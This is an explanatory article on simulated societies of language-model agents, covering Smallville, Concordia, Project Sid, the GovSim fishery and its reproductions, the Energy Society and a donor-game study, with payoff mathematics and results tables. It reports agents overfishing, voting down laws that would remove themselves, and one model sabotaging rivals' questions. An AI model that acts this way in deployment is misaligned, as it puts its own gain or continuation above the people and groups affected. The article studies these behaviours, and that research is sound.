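# Simulated societies as tests of cooperation and reputation in language-model agents

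## How simulated societies of language-model agents work

A simulated society of language-model agents is a computer program in which several characters, each controlled by a large language model, interact under fixed rules. The setting can range from a two-player game with a score to a town with shops, jobs and an election. Researchers use these simulations to test whether the agents cooperate, whether they take account of others' past behaviour, and whether their own behaviour stays consistent over long periods of simulated time. The method comes from agent-based modelling, in which social scientists program many simple actors and study the patterns their interactions produce. Those actors followed hand-coded rules and had no knowledge of the world. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about human life, which makes the new simulations richer but harder to interpret.

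An *agent* is a language model run in a loop with tools and memory, so it can act and see the results. An *arena* is the simulated environment in which several agents meet, and a *run* is one complete execution of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model and a harness, the ordinary code that writes the prompts, stores the memories and calls the tools. Both parts affect the results. The textbook describes tests with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player must work out what a partner knows. An agent built on GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, scored about half the maximum when its harness made it reason explicitly about its partner and check its own moves, but its score fell sharply without those steps.

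### One turn in an arena

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a small town of 25 agents. One turn there shows the whole loop. The turn begins when the server sends an agent a description of what is within its visual range. For example, John Lin, a pharmacist, sees his son Eddy walking in the garden. The harness writes this observation in plain English, with a time stamp, into John's memory stream, a running list of everything the agent has perceived.

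The list soon grows too long for the model to read in full, so the harness has to search it. It gives every memory three scores, rescales each to between 0 and 1, and adds them up. The recency score is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the harness last retrieved the memory, which leaves about 89% of the raw score after one game day. Importance is a grade from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory enters the list (cleaning a room got a 2, asking a crush out on a date an 8). Relevance measures how close the memory's text is in meaning to the current situation. The harness then puts as many of the top-ranked memories into the prompt as will fit.

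This search matters for studies of reputation because an agent can treat a known cheat as a stranger if it retrieves the wrong memories. In Smallville, an agent named Rajiv told an interviewer that he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard about one of the candidates.

With the memories in place, the harness asks the model whether John should carry on with his plan for the day or react to what he has seen. The answer is a sentence, such as that John asks Eddy about his music. Plans sit in the memory stream too, and so do reflections, which are general conclusions that the model draws from recent events two or three times a game day. (Verbs like "remember" and "decide" are shorthand: Park and colleagues compare their agents to animated Disney characters and attribute no genuine agency to them.)

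Next the engine applies the rules. In a simple game this takes a few lines of code that look up a payoff. In Smallville the server moves the character and updates the objects it touches, so that a coffee machine goes from "off" to "brewing coffee". Concordia, a software library from Google, uses a second language model called the game master, after the narrator in tabletop role-playing games. An agent states only what it attempts, and the game master determines what happens (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023, *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*). The game master also updates tracked quantities such as money, can refuse a payment that the agent cannot afford, and sends observations to the agents who would have noticed the event. Finally the program logs the action and the new state, and the next turn starts. Researchers calculate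 their results from that log or from the agents' answers to questions asked afterwards.

Errors easily enter the loop. *Project Sid* (2024), a report from the company Altera on agents in the video game Minecraft, describes an agent that answers "a bagel" when asked what it is eating, though it is eating nothing. The answer goes into later prompts, and the agent stops looking for food. Errors can also pass between agents. Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe, and the part of Abby's harness that handles speech answers "Sure thing!" while the part that handles actions sends her exploring. Bob then tries to mine with a tool he never received. A researcher who counted friendly messages instead of pickaxes would record this exchange as cooperation.

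### The social dilemma and the effect of repetition

Most arenas contain a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone acts that way. *Cooperation* means an action in which the actor gives up something and others or the group benefit, and *defection* is its opposite. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell of the table gives the row player's points first.

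| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore earns more whatever the other does, and two players who both reason this way end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. This argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, which from highest to lowest are the temptation to defect alone (5), the reward for joint cooperation (3), the punishment for joint defection (1), and the lone cooperator's payoff (0).

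Repeating the game changes the players' incentives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in 1950, and the players did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their study, described a strategy now called "grim", in which a player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. He pointed out that if the game has no fixed end, two players using this strategy are in equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by switching.

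How likely must another round be for this to work? Let p be the chance that one more round follows the present one. Two players who keep cooperating each expect 3 + 3p + 3p² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − p). A player who defects now gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, and so

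p ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A player who cheats gains 2 points once but loses 2 points in each later round, so cheating brings no net gain when players can expect at least one more round on average.

The threshold of 0.5 is specific to these payoffs and to a punishment that never ends. Milder punishment requires a higher p. Tit for tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, forgives a defector who returns to cooperation. Against it, a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating and collect 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − p²). Steady cooperation is worth at least as much only if p is at least 2/3. A known final round is even worse for cooperation. Defection in the last round can't be punished, so players have reason to defect then whatever happened before. Cooperating in the round before therefore brings no later benefit, and the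 same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Telling agents that they are in round 10 of 10 thus gives them a different problem from hiding when the game ends. Even above the threshold, two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, so cooperation can last once it exists but may never start.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in a group than between two players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) includes a game called Clean Up, in which players earn points by picking berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river. A player who stops cleaning to punish a shirker also hurts everyone who did their share.

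### Reciprocity, reputation and partners

Grim and tit for tat both rely on *direct reciprocity*, which is cooperation kept up because the same two parties meet again. *Altruistic behaviors and cooperation among gifted adolescents*, a review of the human literature, gives the general form of the condition just derived, which is that another meeting has to be likely enough. *Indirect reciprocity* is cooperation kept up because third parties learn how someone has behaved. It can work between agents who will never meet again, and it depends on how well information travels. An agent's *reputation* is the information others have about its past conduct and can use when deciding how to treat it.

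Reputations affect behaviour only if agents have some rule for using them. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, a mathematical study, divides a social norm into two rules. An action rule tells a player how to treat someone with a given reputation, and an assessment rule determines how each action changes the actor's own reputation. The assessment rule needs more care because it must specify whether refusing to help a known cheat is bad or justified. A simulation that only shows each agent a score for the others leaves both rules to the language model.

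*Persistence* is the degree to which an agent survives and keeps its memory, goals and behavior over a long run. *Drift* is a gradual change in an agent's behavior during a run while its model and instructions stay the same. A mild case occurred in Smallville within two game days. Isabella, an agent planning a Valentine's Day party, rarely turned down other agents' suggestions, including one for a Shakespeare reading. She later told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature, which was not part of her original character.

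Results also depend on who the partners are. In *self-play*, all the agents use copies of one model, while *cross-play* tests an agent with partners driven by other models. Self-play can make a model look better at cooperating than it is, because copies tend to share habits and may coordinate on them without being able to read unfamiliar partners. Leibo and colleagues vary the mix. Sometimes the agents under test are the majority and a few unfamiliar agents join them, and sometimes the agents under test are the visitors. In one variant, every player is a copy of the same agent, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

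Researchers usually measure cooperation by the share of cooperative acts, and reciprocity by how much that share changes after a partner defects or once a partner's record becomes visible. They measure the benefit to agents by payoff, often averaged per agent and sometimes reported with a measure of inequality. They measure persistence by the survival of the agent, or of the resource the group lives on, and by how any of these numbers change over time. A single measure can be misleading. For example, an agent that always cooperates with a partner that always defects has a perfect cooperation rate but, in the table above, a payoff of zero.

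### From tournaments to towns

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited colleagues to submit computer programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and played them against one another. Tit for tat won. Such a contest tests how well a strategy copes with opponents its author has never seen. Leibo and colleagues name Axelrod's tournament as a forerunner of Melting Pot (2021), their suite of more than 80 test scenarios for agents that learn by trial and error. In each scenario, as in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the agents under test know the world from training but have met none of the other agents, called the "background population". In the 2021 experiments, agents trained to maximise the group's reward often coped worse with strangers than agents trained to maximise their own reward, which is a problem for attempts to train cooperation directly.

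Language models then made it possible to set up a society by describing it. In Smallville, released in April 2023, one agent was given the idea of a party. Two game days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it, and five of the 12 invited agents came. The simulation cost thousands of dollars and took several days. Concordia followed in December 2023 as a general toolkit that borrowed Smallville's memory design, and a second version appeared in 2025. *Project Sid* ran Minecraft societies of 10 to more than 1,000 agents. Agents in groups of 30 took on roles such as farmer, miner and guard, and a population of 500 picked up the vocabulary of a joke religion from 20 agents instructed to spread it. Above 1,000 agents, the server could no longer keep up, and some agents stopped responding. The report notes that the agents lack robust innate drives, such as survival or curiosity, and that the simulation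 cannot show institutions arising from nothing because the models have learned from human writing.

### What a simulation can be evidence for

Researchers use simulations to support claims about how the models act in the simulation itself, how people would act, and how agents will act once deployed. In *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction among users of Concordia. Some want to compare AI systems and need standard scenarios, clear scores and cross-play. Others want to model the real world and need predictions they can check against it. A third group wants good stories. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that no single scenario serves all these purposes equally well.

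Claims limited to the models and environment tested are the easiest to support, but they still require repeated runs, because a small difference in one agent's output can change everything that follows. *Project Sid* contains both strong and weak examples. In its tax experiment, 25 agents paid about 20% of their goods into a common chest, as the law required. In a run where agitators got the rate lowered to between 5 and 10%, payments fell to 9%. The team did four runs per condition, and payments stayed level in a control where the law stayed fixed however the agents voted. These results are decent evidence that changing the written rule changed what these agents paid. The religion result comes from a single run, and the researchers inferred belief from vocabulary, counting an agent as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster".

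Claims about people need data from people. In their 2023 paper on Concordia, Vezhnevets and colleagues rank the possible evidence from strongest to weakest: effects in real life, controlled experiments, observational data, and agreement with existing theory. They also warn against simply asking a language model to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, since its training data includes many papers on the game. Many researchers get around this by hiding the same payoffs in a new story. The problem is worse for whole societies because, as van Duijn and colleagues note, a norm that seems to emerge among the agents may come straight from the training data. It also isn't enough for the behaviour to look human. In Smallville, 100 human judges ranked the agents' interview answers as more believable than answers that crowdworkers had written in character, but this measures the judges' impressions and is very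 weak evidence of what real townspeople would do. Park and colleagues suspected that training to follow instructions had made their agents too polite and too cooperative.

For a claim about deployed agents, that excess politeness is a property of the model rather than a flaw in the simulation, and it may well carry over into real use. It may not last once agents handle money and deal with customers and people who try to exploit them. The best evidence on this comes from *live settings*, where agents deal with real people and their actions have effects outside the test. Without a live setting, a test can at least vary the mix of agents. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer of self-driving cars, which cannot know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and whose share may change from one day to the next. A company that releases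 a negotiating or purchasing agent is in much the same position, and a cooperation rate from self-play covers only the case in which every agent in the market runs on its model.

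## A shared fishery in the GovSim simulation

Two-player games leave out a problem familiar to fishing villages and herders, where many people draw on one stock and whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. Economists call such a stock a *common-pool resource*. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation of this problem called GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, which several later studies reuse. Newer models have long since replaced the ones it tested, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3, so the original scores don't describe current models. Those scores left it unclear whether agents that empty a lake are being greedy or have failed to work out how much they can safely take, and that question is still open.

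### How the fishery works

Five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. At the start of each month, each agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the program carries out all the choices at once. A moderator playing the mayor then announces what everyone caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. A run lasts 12 months but ends early if the fishery collapses, meaning the stock falls below 5 tons. All five agents normally use the same model, with a memory design adapted from Smallville. Each agent is instructed to maximise its own income over "many months" and isn't told which month is the last.

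If the stock is h tons and the agents catch x tons in total, next month's stock is 2(h − x) or 100, whichever is smaller. The stock does not shrink as long as x is no more than h/2. A full lake can therefore supply 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the total catch of 60 leaves 40, which grow to 80. The next catch of 60 leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to catch 60 tons again, but only 40 are left, so they empty the lake.

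Each agent still has a reason to take more than its share. Suppose one agent catches 20 tons while the other four catch 10 each. The lake falls to 80 tons the next month, and the group has to cut its total catch to 30 tons, or 6 each, to refill it. Over the two months, the overfisher gets 26 tons because it keeps all of its extra catch and bears only a fifth of the later cut. The others get 16 tons each, and steady fishing would have given everyone 20.

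Two other scenarios use the same mathematics, one with shepherds grazing flocks on a shared pasture and the other with factory owners polluting a shared river. The main measure is survival time, the number of months the resource lasts. Piatti and colleagues also report the survival rate (the share of runs that reach month 12), the average total catch per agent, and over-usage (the share of individual catches above the sustainable level).

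### The results of 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each of 15 models five times in all three scenarios. Of the 45 combinations of model and scenario, 43 collapsed. Only GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted, both in the fishery. The count is strict, since the 43 include Claude 3 Opus in the pasture, which survived in four of five runs. But most of the failures were far worse. In the fishery, eight of the 15 models emptied the lake in the first month of every run. Their agents averaged 20 tons each, when careful fishing would have brought in 120. They had no chance to agree on a limit, because the first conversation comes after the first catch.

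Another test added a deliberately greedy agent to a group that was doing well. Four GPT-4-turbo agents fished for three months, then a newcomer joined with instructions to make money and not to care whether any fish were left. It took a large first catch but cut back after talking with the others. All runs reached month 12, although the average catch per agent fell from 109 to 81 tons. In the pasture and river scenarios, no run with a newcomer survived.

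### Adding a reminder and removing the talk

Moral philosophers have long proposed testing an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, and they applied it by adding a warning to each agent's memory that the stock will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated number of tons. On average, the warning lengthened survival by 4 months and raised the catch per agent by 29 tons. Llama-3-70B's survival time rose from 1 month to the full 12 in the fishery and the river, but it still destroyed the pasture in the first month.

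It's hard to credit this improvement to moral reasoning, because the sentence also gives the agent the sustainable catch, which it would otherwise have to calculate. Silverio et al. (2026) concluded in *Reproducibility Study* that most of the gain came from this number. In their tests, prompts with explicit figures consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

Piatti and colleagues also removed the group chat for the four models that had survived longest. Over-usage rose by about 22 percentage points, from roughly a quarter of all catches to nearly half. Survival time fell by about a month on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.109), and the effect varied widely by model and scenario. GPT-4o lasted all 12 months in the fishery with or without the chat, but in the river scenario its survival time dropped from 9.2 months to 2.4 without it. Qwen-110B lasted longer in the fishery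 when its agents could not talk. So talking reduced overfishing, but the evidence that it prevented collapse is weak.

### What the reproductions found

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery with eight of the original models and three runs per setup. Both claims it checked held up. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o survived unaided while the smaller models did not, and the universalization sentence extended survival by 10 months for Llama-3-8B and 11 for GPT-3.5. Among the models new to the test, DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months with a nearly perfect catch, and GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake immediately without the universalization sentence but lasted the full year with it.

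Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, likewise reproduced the claim about model size. They added models trained to reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1. These did better than general-purpose models of similar size but used more computation. Older models needed an explicit limit in the prompt much more than newer ones did. By 2026 the claim that only the largest models succeed no longer held, as Silverio et al. found that a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 could sustain the lake.

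Curvo and colleagues also mixed models in one group, a small case of cross-play.

| Group | Runs reaching month 12 | Average survival (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | all | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 1 in 3 | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | none | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | none | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | none | 3.7 |

One GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month, then cut back after its partners proposed a limit. Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can lead weak ones to behave better. The conversations support this, but the last row of the table shows that strong partners are not always enough. Four GPT-4-turbo agents managed the lake perfectly among themselves but could not save it when they shared it with one weaker agent.

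Giving the instructions in Japanese made little difference. Curvo and colleagues had wondered whether the emphasis on group harmony in Japanese culture would carry over to models instructed in Japanese. DeepSeek-V3 still survived 12 months and GPT-4o-mini 1, while GPT-4o went from 12 to 11. This was a light test, using a machine translation that a Japanese speaker only partly checked.

Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with something harmful but kept the mathematical structure the same. The agents share a house where trash piles up, and each must give up time and resources to remove it. Eight of 11 models survived every run, compared with three of the same 11 in the fishery. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make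 a gain, and from the many examples of shared chores in the training data. The difference may also have a simpler cause, since a model that picks large numbers without thinking would overfish the lake but keep the house clean.

### Greed or miscalculation?

Collapse in the first month is poor evidence of selfishness, because it hurts a selfish agent too. If the other four each take 10 tons, an agent that takes the rest gets 60 tons once, whereas steady fishing would have brought it 120 over the year. Taking everything makes sense only if the agent expects the others to empty the lake anyway, since its own restraint would then save nothing. Every agent is also instructed to maximise its own income, so even calculated overfishing would partly reflect the prompt.

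Piatti and colleagues attribute the overfishing to a failure to think through the long-term effects of greedy actions. To test this, they gave each model four kinds of short problem outside the game, 150 of each. One kind asked for the largest catch per agent that would keep the stock steady if everyone caught the same amount. Another asked how much the model would catch. In the fishery, Llama-3-70B calculated the limit correctly every time but chose a sustainable catch only 4% of the time. GPT-4o scored 97% on the calculation and 53% on the choice. Some weaker models struggled with the calculation (Claude 3 Haiku got it right 9% of the time), so miscalculation explains part of the overfishing.

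The stronger models failed for a different reason. They could find the limit when asked, but often didn't use it when deciding how much to take. Knowing the consequences didn't guarantee restraint either. In the pasture problems, GPT-3.5 correctly predicted next month's grass 91% of the time but chose a sustainable number of flocks 1% of the time. The universalization results mostly fit this explanation, since including the limit in the prompt often changed the model's choice even though the payoffs stayed the same. But it doesn't explain why Llama-3-70B ignored the limit in the pasture even after the prompt had supplied it.

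The choices a model made alone also predicted its survival time in GovSim better than its calculations did (R² of 0.92 against 0.76). This is partly to be expected, because the question each model answered alone is almost the same as the first move of the game, and for most models the first move decided the outcome.

### Newer models and a shrinking lake

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran the fishery with eight models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Earlier follow-ups had added elected leaders, sanctions and reputation to such games, and Rehm added hunger and lawmaking. Each agent needs 7 tons a month and leaves the game for good if its catch and savings can't cover that. In half the conditions, the agents can also propose laws as short Python programs, which take effect if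 a majority votes for them.

With a full lake and no laws, the fishery survived to the end in 72.5% of the 40 runs. That is much better than most models managed in 2024, though the rules differ too much for an exact comparison. The failure rate is still high for an easy problem, since the lake can supply 50 tons a month and the agents need only 35. In 52.5% of runs, the fishery survived and nobody starved. The figure was 75% with lawmaking, but the difference is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for running six such tests.

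Rehm then let the lake's capacity shrink to 56 tons, so that it could supply only 28 tons a month when the five agents needed 35. No runs lasted to the end without starvation when the agents had no laws, and 2.5% did when they had laws. Letting the models reason at greater length raised that share to 27.5%, and all of those successful runs involved removing members from the group. A starting treasury of 100 units also raised the share to 27.5%, mostly because the agents divided the treasury among themselves and kept everyone in the group.

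Miscalculation cannot be the main explanation, because the agents often wrote laws that would have reduced the number of agents to feed, then voted those laws down. When a preview of a law named the agents it would remove, those agents voted for it 6% of the time. Simple selfishness doesn't fit well either, because the agents who would have stayed voted for such laws only 18% of the time.

Agents' decisions depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and the timing of the removal. In a separate test on a fixed law, under the same severe scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note about acting in one's own interest cut it to 2.5%. In a replay of another law, agents approved a removal 8% of the time when the preview named the victim and 55% when the removal would come in a later round. Two-thirds of the voters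 in the deferred case mentioned the removal in their explanations, so most had noticed it. With swings this large, it makes little sense to call a model selfish or selfless based on one prompt.

### Survival pressure in the Energy Society

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues varied the motive directly in *The Energy Society* (July 2026). Their simulation has no shared stock. Each agent has its own energy and uses some for every token (a small unit of text) it produces, including the tokens it uses to reason. An agent that runs out shuts down until another agent donates energy to it. Each call uses 0.015 × T × √S units of energy, where T is the number of tokens and S is the size of the model in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens thus use 30 units for a model with 4 billion parameters and 45 for one with 9 billion.

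Agents earn energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty. Those who answer the same question correctly split the reward. In each round, the agents recommend actions to one another, then each decides alone whether to attempt a question, donate or do nothing. Hansen and colleagues used five small models, one per agent, for 30 rounds with five random seeds. They prompted the agents to maximise their own energy in the competitive condition and the group's total energy in the cooperative condition.

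| | Competitive | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds active, three smallest models | 30 each | 23.8, 30 and 28.8 |
| Rounds active, Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Rounds active, Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| Share of actions spent on donations | 0% for all | 0% to 29% |

Competing agents never donated. Under the cooperative goal, the small models gave energy mainly to the two larger ones, and two of the small models sometimes shut down as a result. The agents were pursuing the cooperative goal, but these donations were probably a mistake. The larger models earned back only 0.45 and 0.36 units for each unit they spent, so giving them energy tended to reduce the total that all the agents were trying to maximise. Each of the three small models earned more than it spent in the competitive condition, while no agent did in the cooperative condition.

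Talking here used up tokens that agents needed to stay active, unlike in GovSim. When Hansen and colleagues removed the recommendations, agents chose the same question 21 times per run instead of about 13 in the competitive condition. They also saved so many tokens that the largest model stayed active for 15.6 rounds instead of 5.2. Removing the memory of past rounds made the agents more reckless, and hard questions rose from about 37% to 57% of their attempts. When all models were charged the same rate per token, whatever their size, all the agents survived and none donated in either condition.

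A final variant let agents spend 10 units of energy to sabotage a question so that no one could earn anything from it. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in total, all in the competitive condition. The low number is weak evidence of goodwill, because sabotage uses energy and earns none, so an agent maximizing only its own total would also have avoided it.

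## The donor game played over generations

Biologists and economists use the *donor game* to study cooperation between strangers who deal with each other only once. These strangers lack two advantages of the five agents in the GovSim fishery, who meet every month and hear a moderator announce what each of them caught. Each round of the donor game pairs the players at random and makes one player in each pair the donor. The donor can give up an amount c so that the recipient gains a larger amount b, or keep what it has. The two do not meet again, so only indirect reciprocity can make giving worthwhile.

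### When a good record is worth its cost

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out when such giving can last. They gave each player an *image score*, which rises by one when the player gives and falls by one when it refuses. Players called discriminators give only to recipients with a high enough score. In the simplest version, the score depends only on a player's last act, and a donor knows the recipient's score with probability q. A discriminator who doesn't know the score assumes it is good.

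Consider a player surrounded by discriminators. If it refuses to give, it saves c. The next time it is a recipient, its partner knows about the refusal with probability q and then withholds b. The expected loss is qb, so giving pays only if qb > c, which means

q > c/b.

If gifts double on receipt, c/b is 1/2, and donors must know their partner's record more than half the time.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. The game must also last long enough for players to benefit from their reputations, and Nowak and Sigmund put the minimum average number of rounds at (bq + c)/(bq − c). With doubled gifts, the minimum is 3 rounds if everyone knows every record, 5 if q is 0.75 and 11 if q is 0.6. The population must also start with enough discriminators, because a few of them among defectors waste their gifts.

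The condition is harder to meet in larger groups. In one set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen bystanders saw each act, so the share of the group that witnessed it shrank as groups grew. Cooperative strategies averaged 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

### Justified refusal

An image score counts acts regardless of the recipient. Suppose Ana refuses to give to Ben, who has never given anything to anyone. Her refusal helps the group, because defectors thrive if nobody turns them away. But her score falls as if she had been selfish, so the next donor may refuse her.

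Players who give to everyone avoid this loss. In Nowak and Sigmund's long simulations, these players spread by chance among the discriminators until they were numerous enough for defectors to exploit. Defectors then took over, discriminators eventually displaced them, and the cycle began again.

The remedy is to lower a player's reputation for refusing to help only if the recipient deserved help. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) describes a simple norm that does this. The table gives the donor's new reputation under this norm.

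| | Recipient is good | Recipient is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor gives** | good | bad |
| **Donor refuses** | bad | good |

To use this table, an observer has to know the recipient's reputation, which depends on how the recipient treated an earlier partner, whose own reputation also matters, and so on. Brandt and Sigmund (2005) point out in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard* that this demands a lot of the players, and that rumour could supply the information but is open to error and manipulation. They also report that Ohtsuki and Iwasa examined some 4,096 strategies based on good and bad reputations and found eight that are evolutionarily stable, all of which excuse a justified refusal. According to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, cooperation approaches 100% when everyone follows one of these "leading eight" norms.

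### Twelve agents over ten generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) asked whether language models would arrive at such a norm without being given one. Their agents can copy and modify successful strategies, a form of *cultural evolution*, in which behaviour spreads through learning instead of genes.

Each run starts with 12 agents, all using the same model. Each agent gets a prompt with an explanation of the game and instructions to think briefly, then state its strategy in one sentence. Every agent receives 10 units. The game lasts 12 rounds, though the agents don't know this. A donor may give up any amount, and the recipient gets double that amount. Donors and recipients swap roles after each round.

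Before deciding, the donor receives its own strategy, both players' current resources, and a short trace of past behavior. In an example from round 4, the trace shows that the partner gave away 60% of its resources in round 3, that the recipient of that gift had given 50% to someone else in round 2, and that the recipient of that second gift had given 50% in round 1. The trace covers at most three steps. Vallinder and Hughes chose this trace as the least information that would still allow a norm of justified refusal. From the second round on, it always includes the partner's last act, so q is 1 and the classical condition is easily met.

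Some pairs of agents in the donor game must meet more than once, although Vallinder and Hughes write that none do. The game has 12 rounds, and if roles alternate, each agent can be paired only with the six agents in the opposite role. The repeats probably matter little, since the prompt doesn't tell donors how their partner treated them before.

Each generation plays the game twice, the second time with the roles reversed, because recipients in the last round have an advantage. The six agents with the most units, averaged over the two games, survive into the next generation. Six newcomers then see the survivors' strategies and final scores, along with the instruction "Modify this advice to create your own strategy." Some randomness in the model's output keeps the new strategies from being identical. This repeats for ten generations.

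The agents know that only the richer half will survive. This gives them an extra reason to donate less, because every gift enriches a rival for one of the six places.

### What the 2024 models did

Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by the average number of units at the end of a game. Gifts compound, so this measure greatly magnifies differences in generosity. If all donors give the same share in every round, the rules produce these averages:

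| Share given | Average units after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 25% | 53 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | 3,483 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Five runs with each model gave very different results. The averages reached thousands of units in the best runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hundreds in the best runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash, while GPT-4o stayed below 40. A gap of more than a hundred to one corresponds roughly to the difference between giving three-quarters and giving slightly less than one quarter.

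| Model | Trend over ten generations | Opening gift in a sample strategy, first and last generation | Encounters with punishment, where allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | cooperation grew in 3 of 5 runs | 40%, then 62% | 0.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no steady trend, with some rises and crashes | no figure given | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | fell in all 5 runs | 20%, then 6% | 1.65% |

The variation between Claude's runs is as striking as the difference between models. First-generation agents gave an average of 44% and 47% in the two runs that failed, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society slides into defection without some minimum of early generosity. That is plausible, but even if early generosity made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that the two runs that started lowest were the two that failed.

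The punishment column comes from a second experiment, in which donors could also spend x units to take 2x away from the recipient. Gemini's agents punished often and ended up much poorer, while little changed for GPT-4o. Claude's average rose, although its agents punished in only about one encounter in 1,700. Vallinder and Hughes interpret the rise as good use of the new option, but there are other possible explanations. The threat of punishment alone may have kept the agents generous, the wording of the new prompt may have changed their strategies, or the rise may be due to chance, since Claude's results already varied a lot between runs.

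Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 made no qualitative difference. This fits the theory, because c/b stays below 1 in each case and the agents always know their partner's last act. Shortening the trace to one step weakened the growth of cooperation in Claude and removed it in Gemini. A sample Claude strategy from the tenth generation doesn't use the longer trace to excuse justified refusals. It gives a weighted average of the donations in the trace, with 76% of the weight on the partner's own gift and 19% on the gift made by the agent the partner had dealt with, and then adds a bonus. Under this rule, an agent who refuses a miser gets less than one who refuses a generous agent, which is the opposite of stern judging. Vallinder and Hughes allow that a longer trace may instead help by giving agents more information about how generous the population is.

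### Selection or a habit of rewriting

Cooperation could grow over the generations because generous agents earn more and survive. It could also grow because Claude tends to make a strategy more generous when asked to modify it, almost regardless of the game's results. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility themselves. The more generous agents survived in six generations of the best Claude run and two of the best GPT-4o run, so selection may have played some part. But Claude's newcomers were also often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and GPT-4o's were less so. The study had no control in which six agents survived at random, which would help separate the two explanations.

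Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, included that kind of control in a different experiment. They gave 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same multiplication problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the instructions that a model reads before each task. In one market, agents paid a fine for wrong answers. In another, they paid for every token they produced but lost nothing for mistakes. When an agent went bankrupt, the model wrote a variation on the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, and a new agent with the new prompt replaced the bankrupt one. The neutral condition had no money, and the program replaced two agents at random each round.

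| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37%, then 94% | 312, then 443 |
| Charge per token | 37%, then 10% | 309, then 160 |
| Neutral | 38%, then 67% | 310, then 383 |

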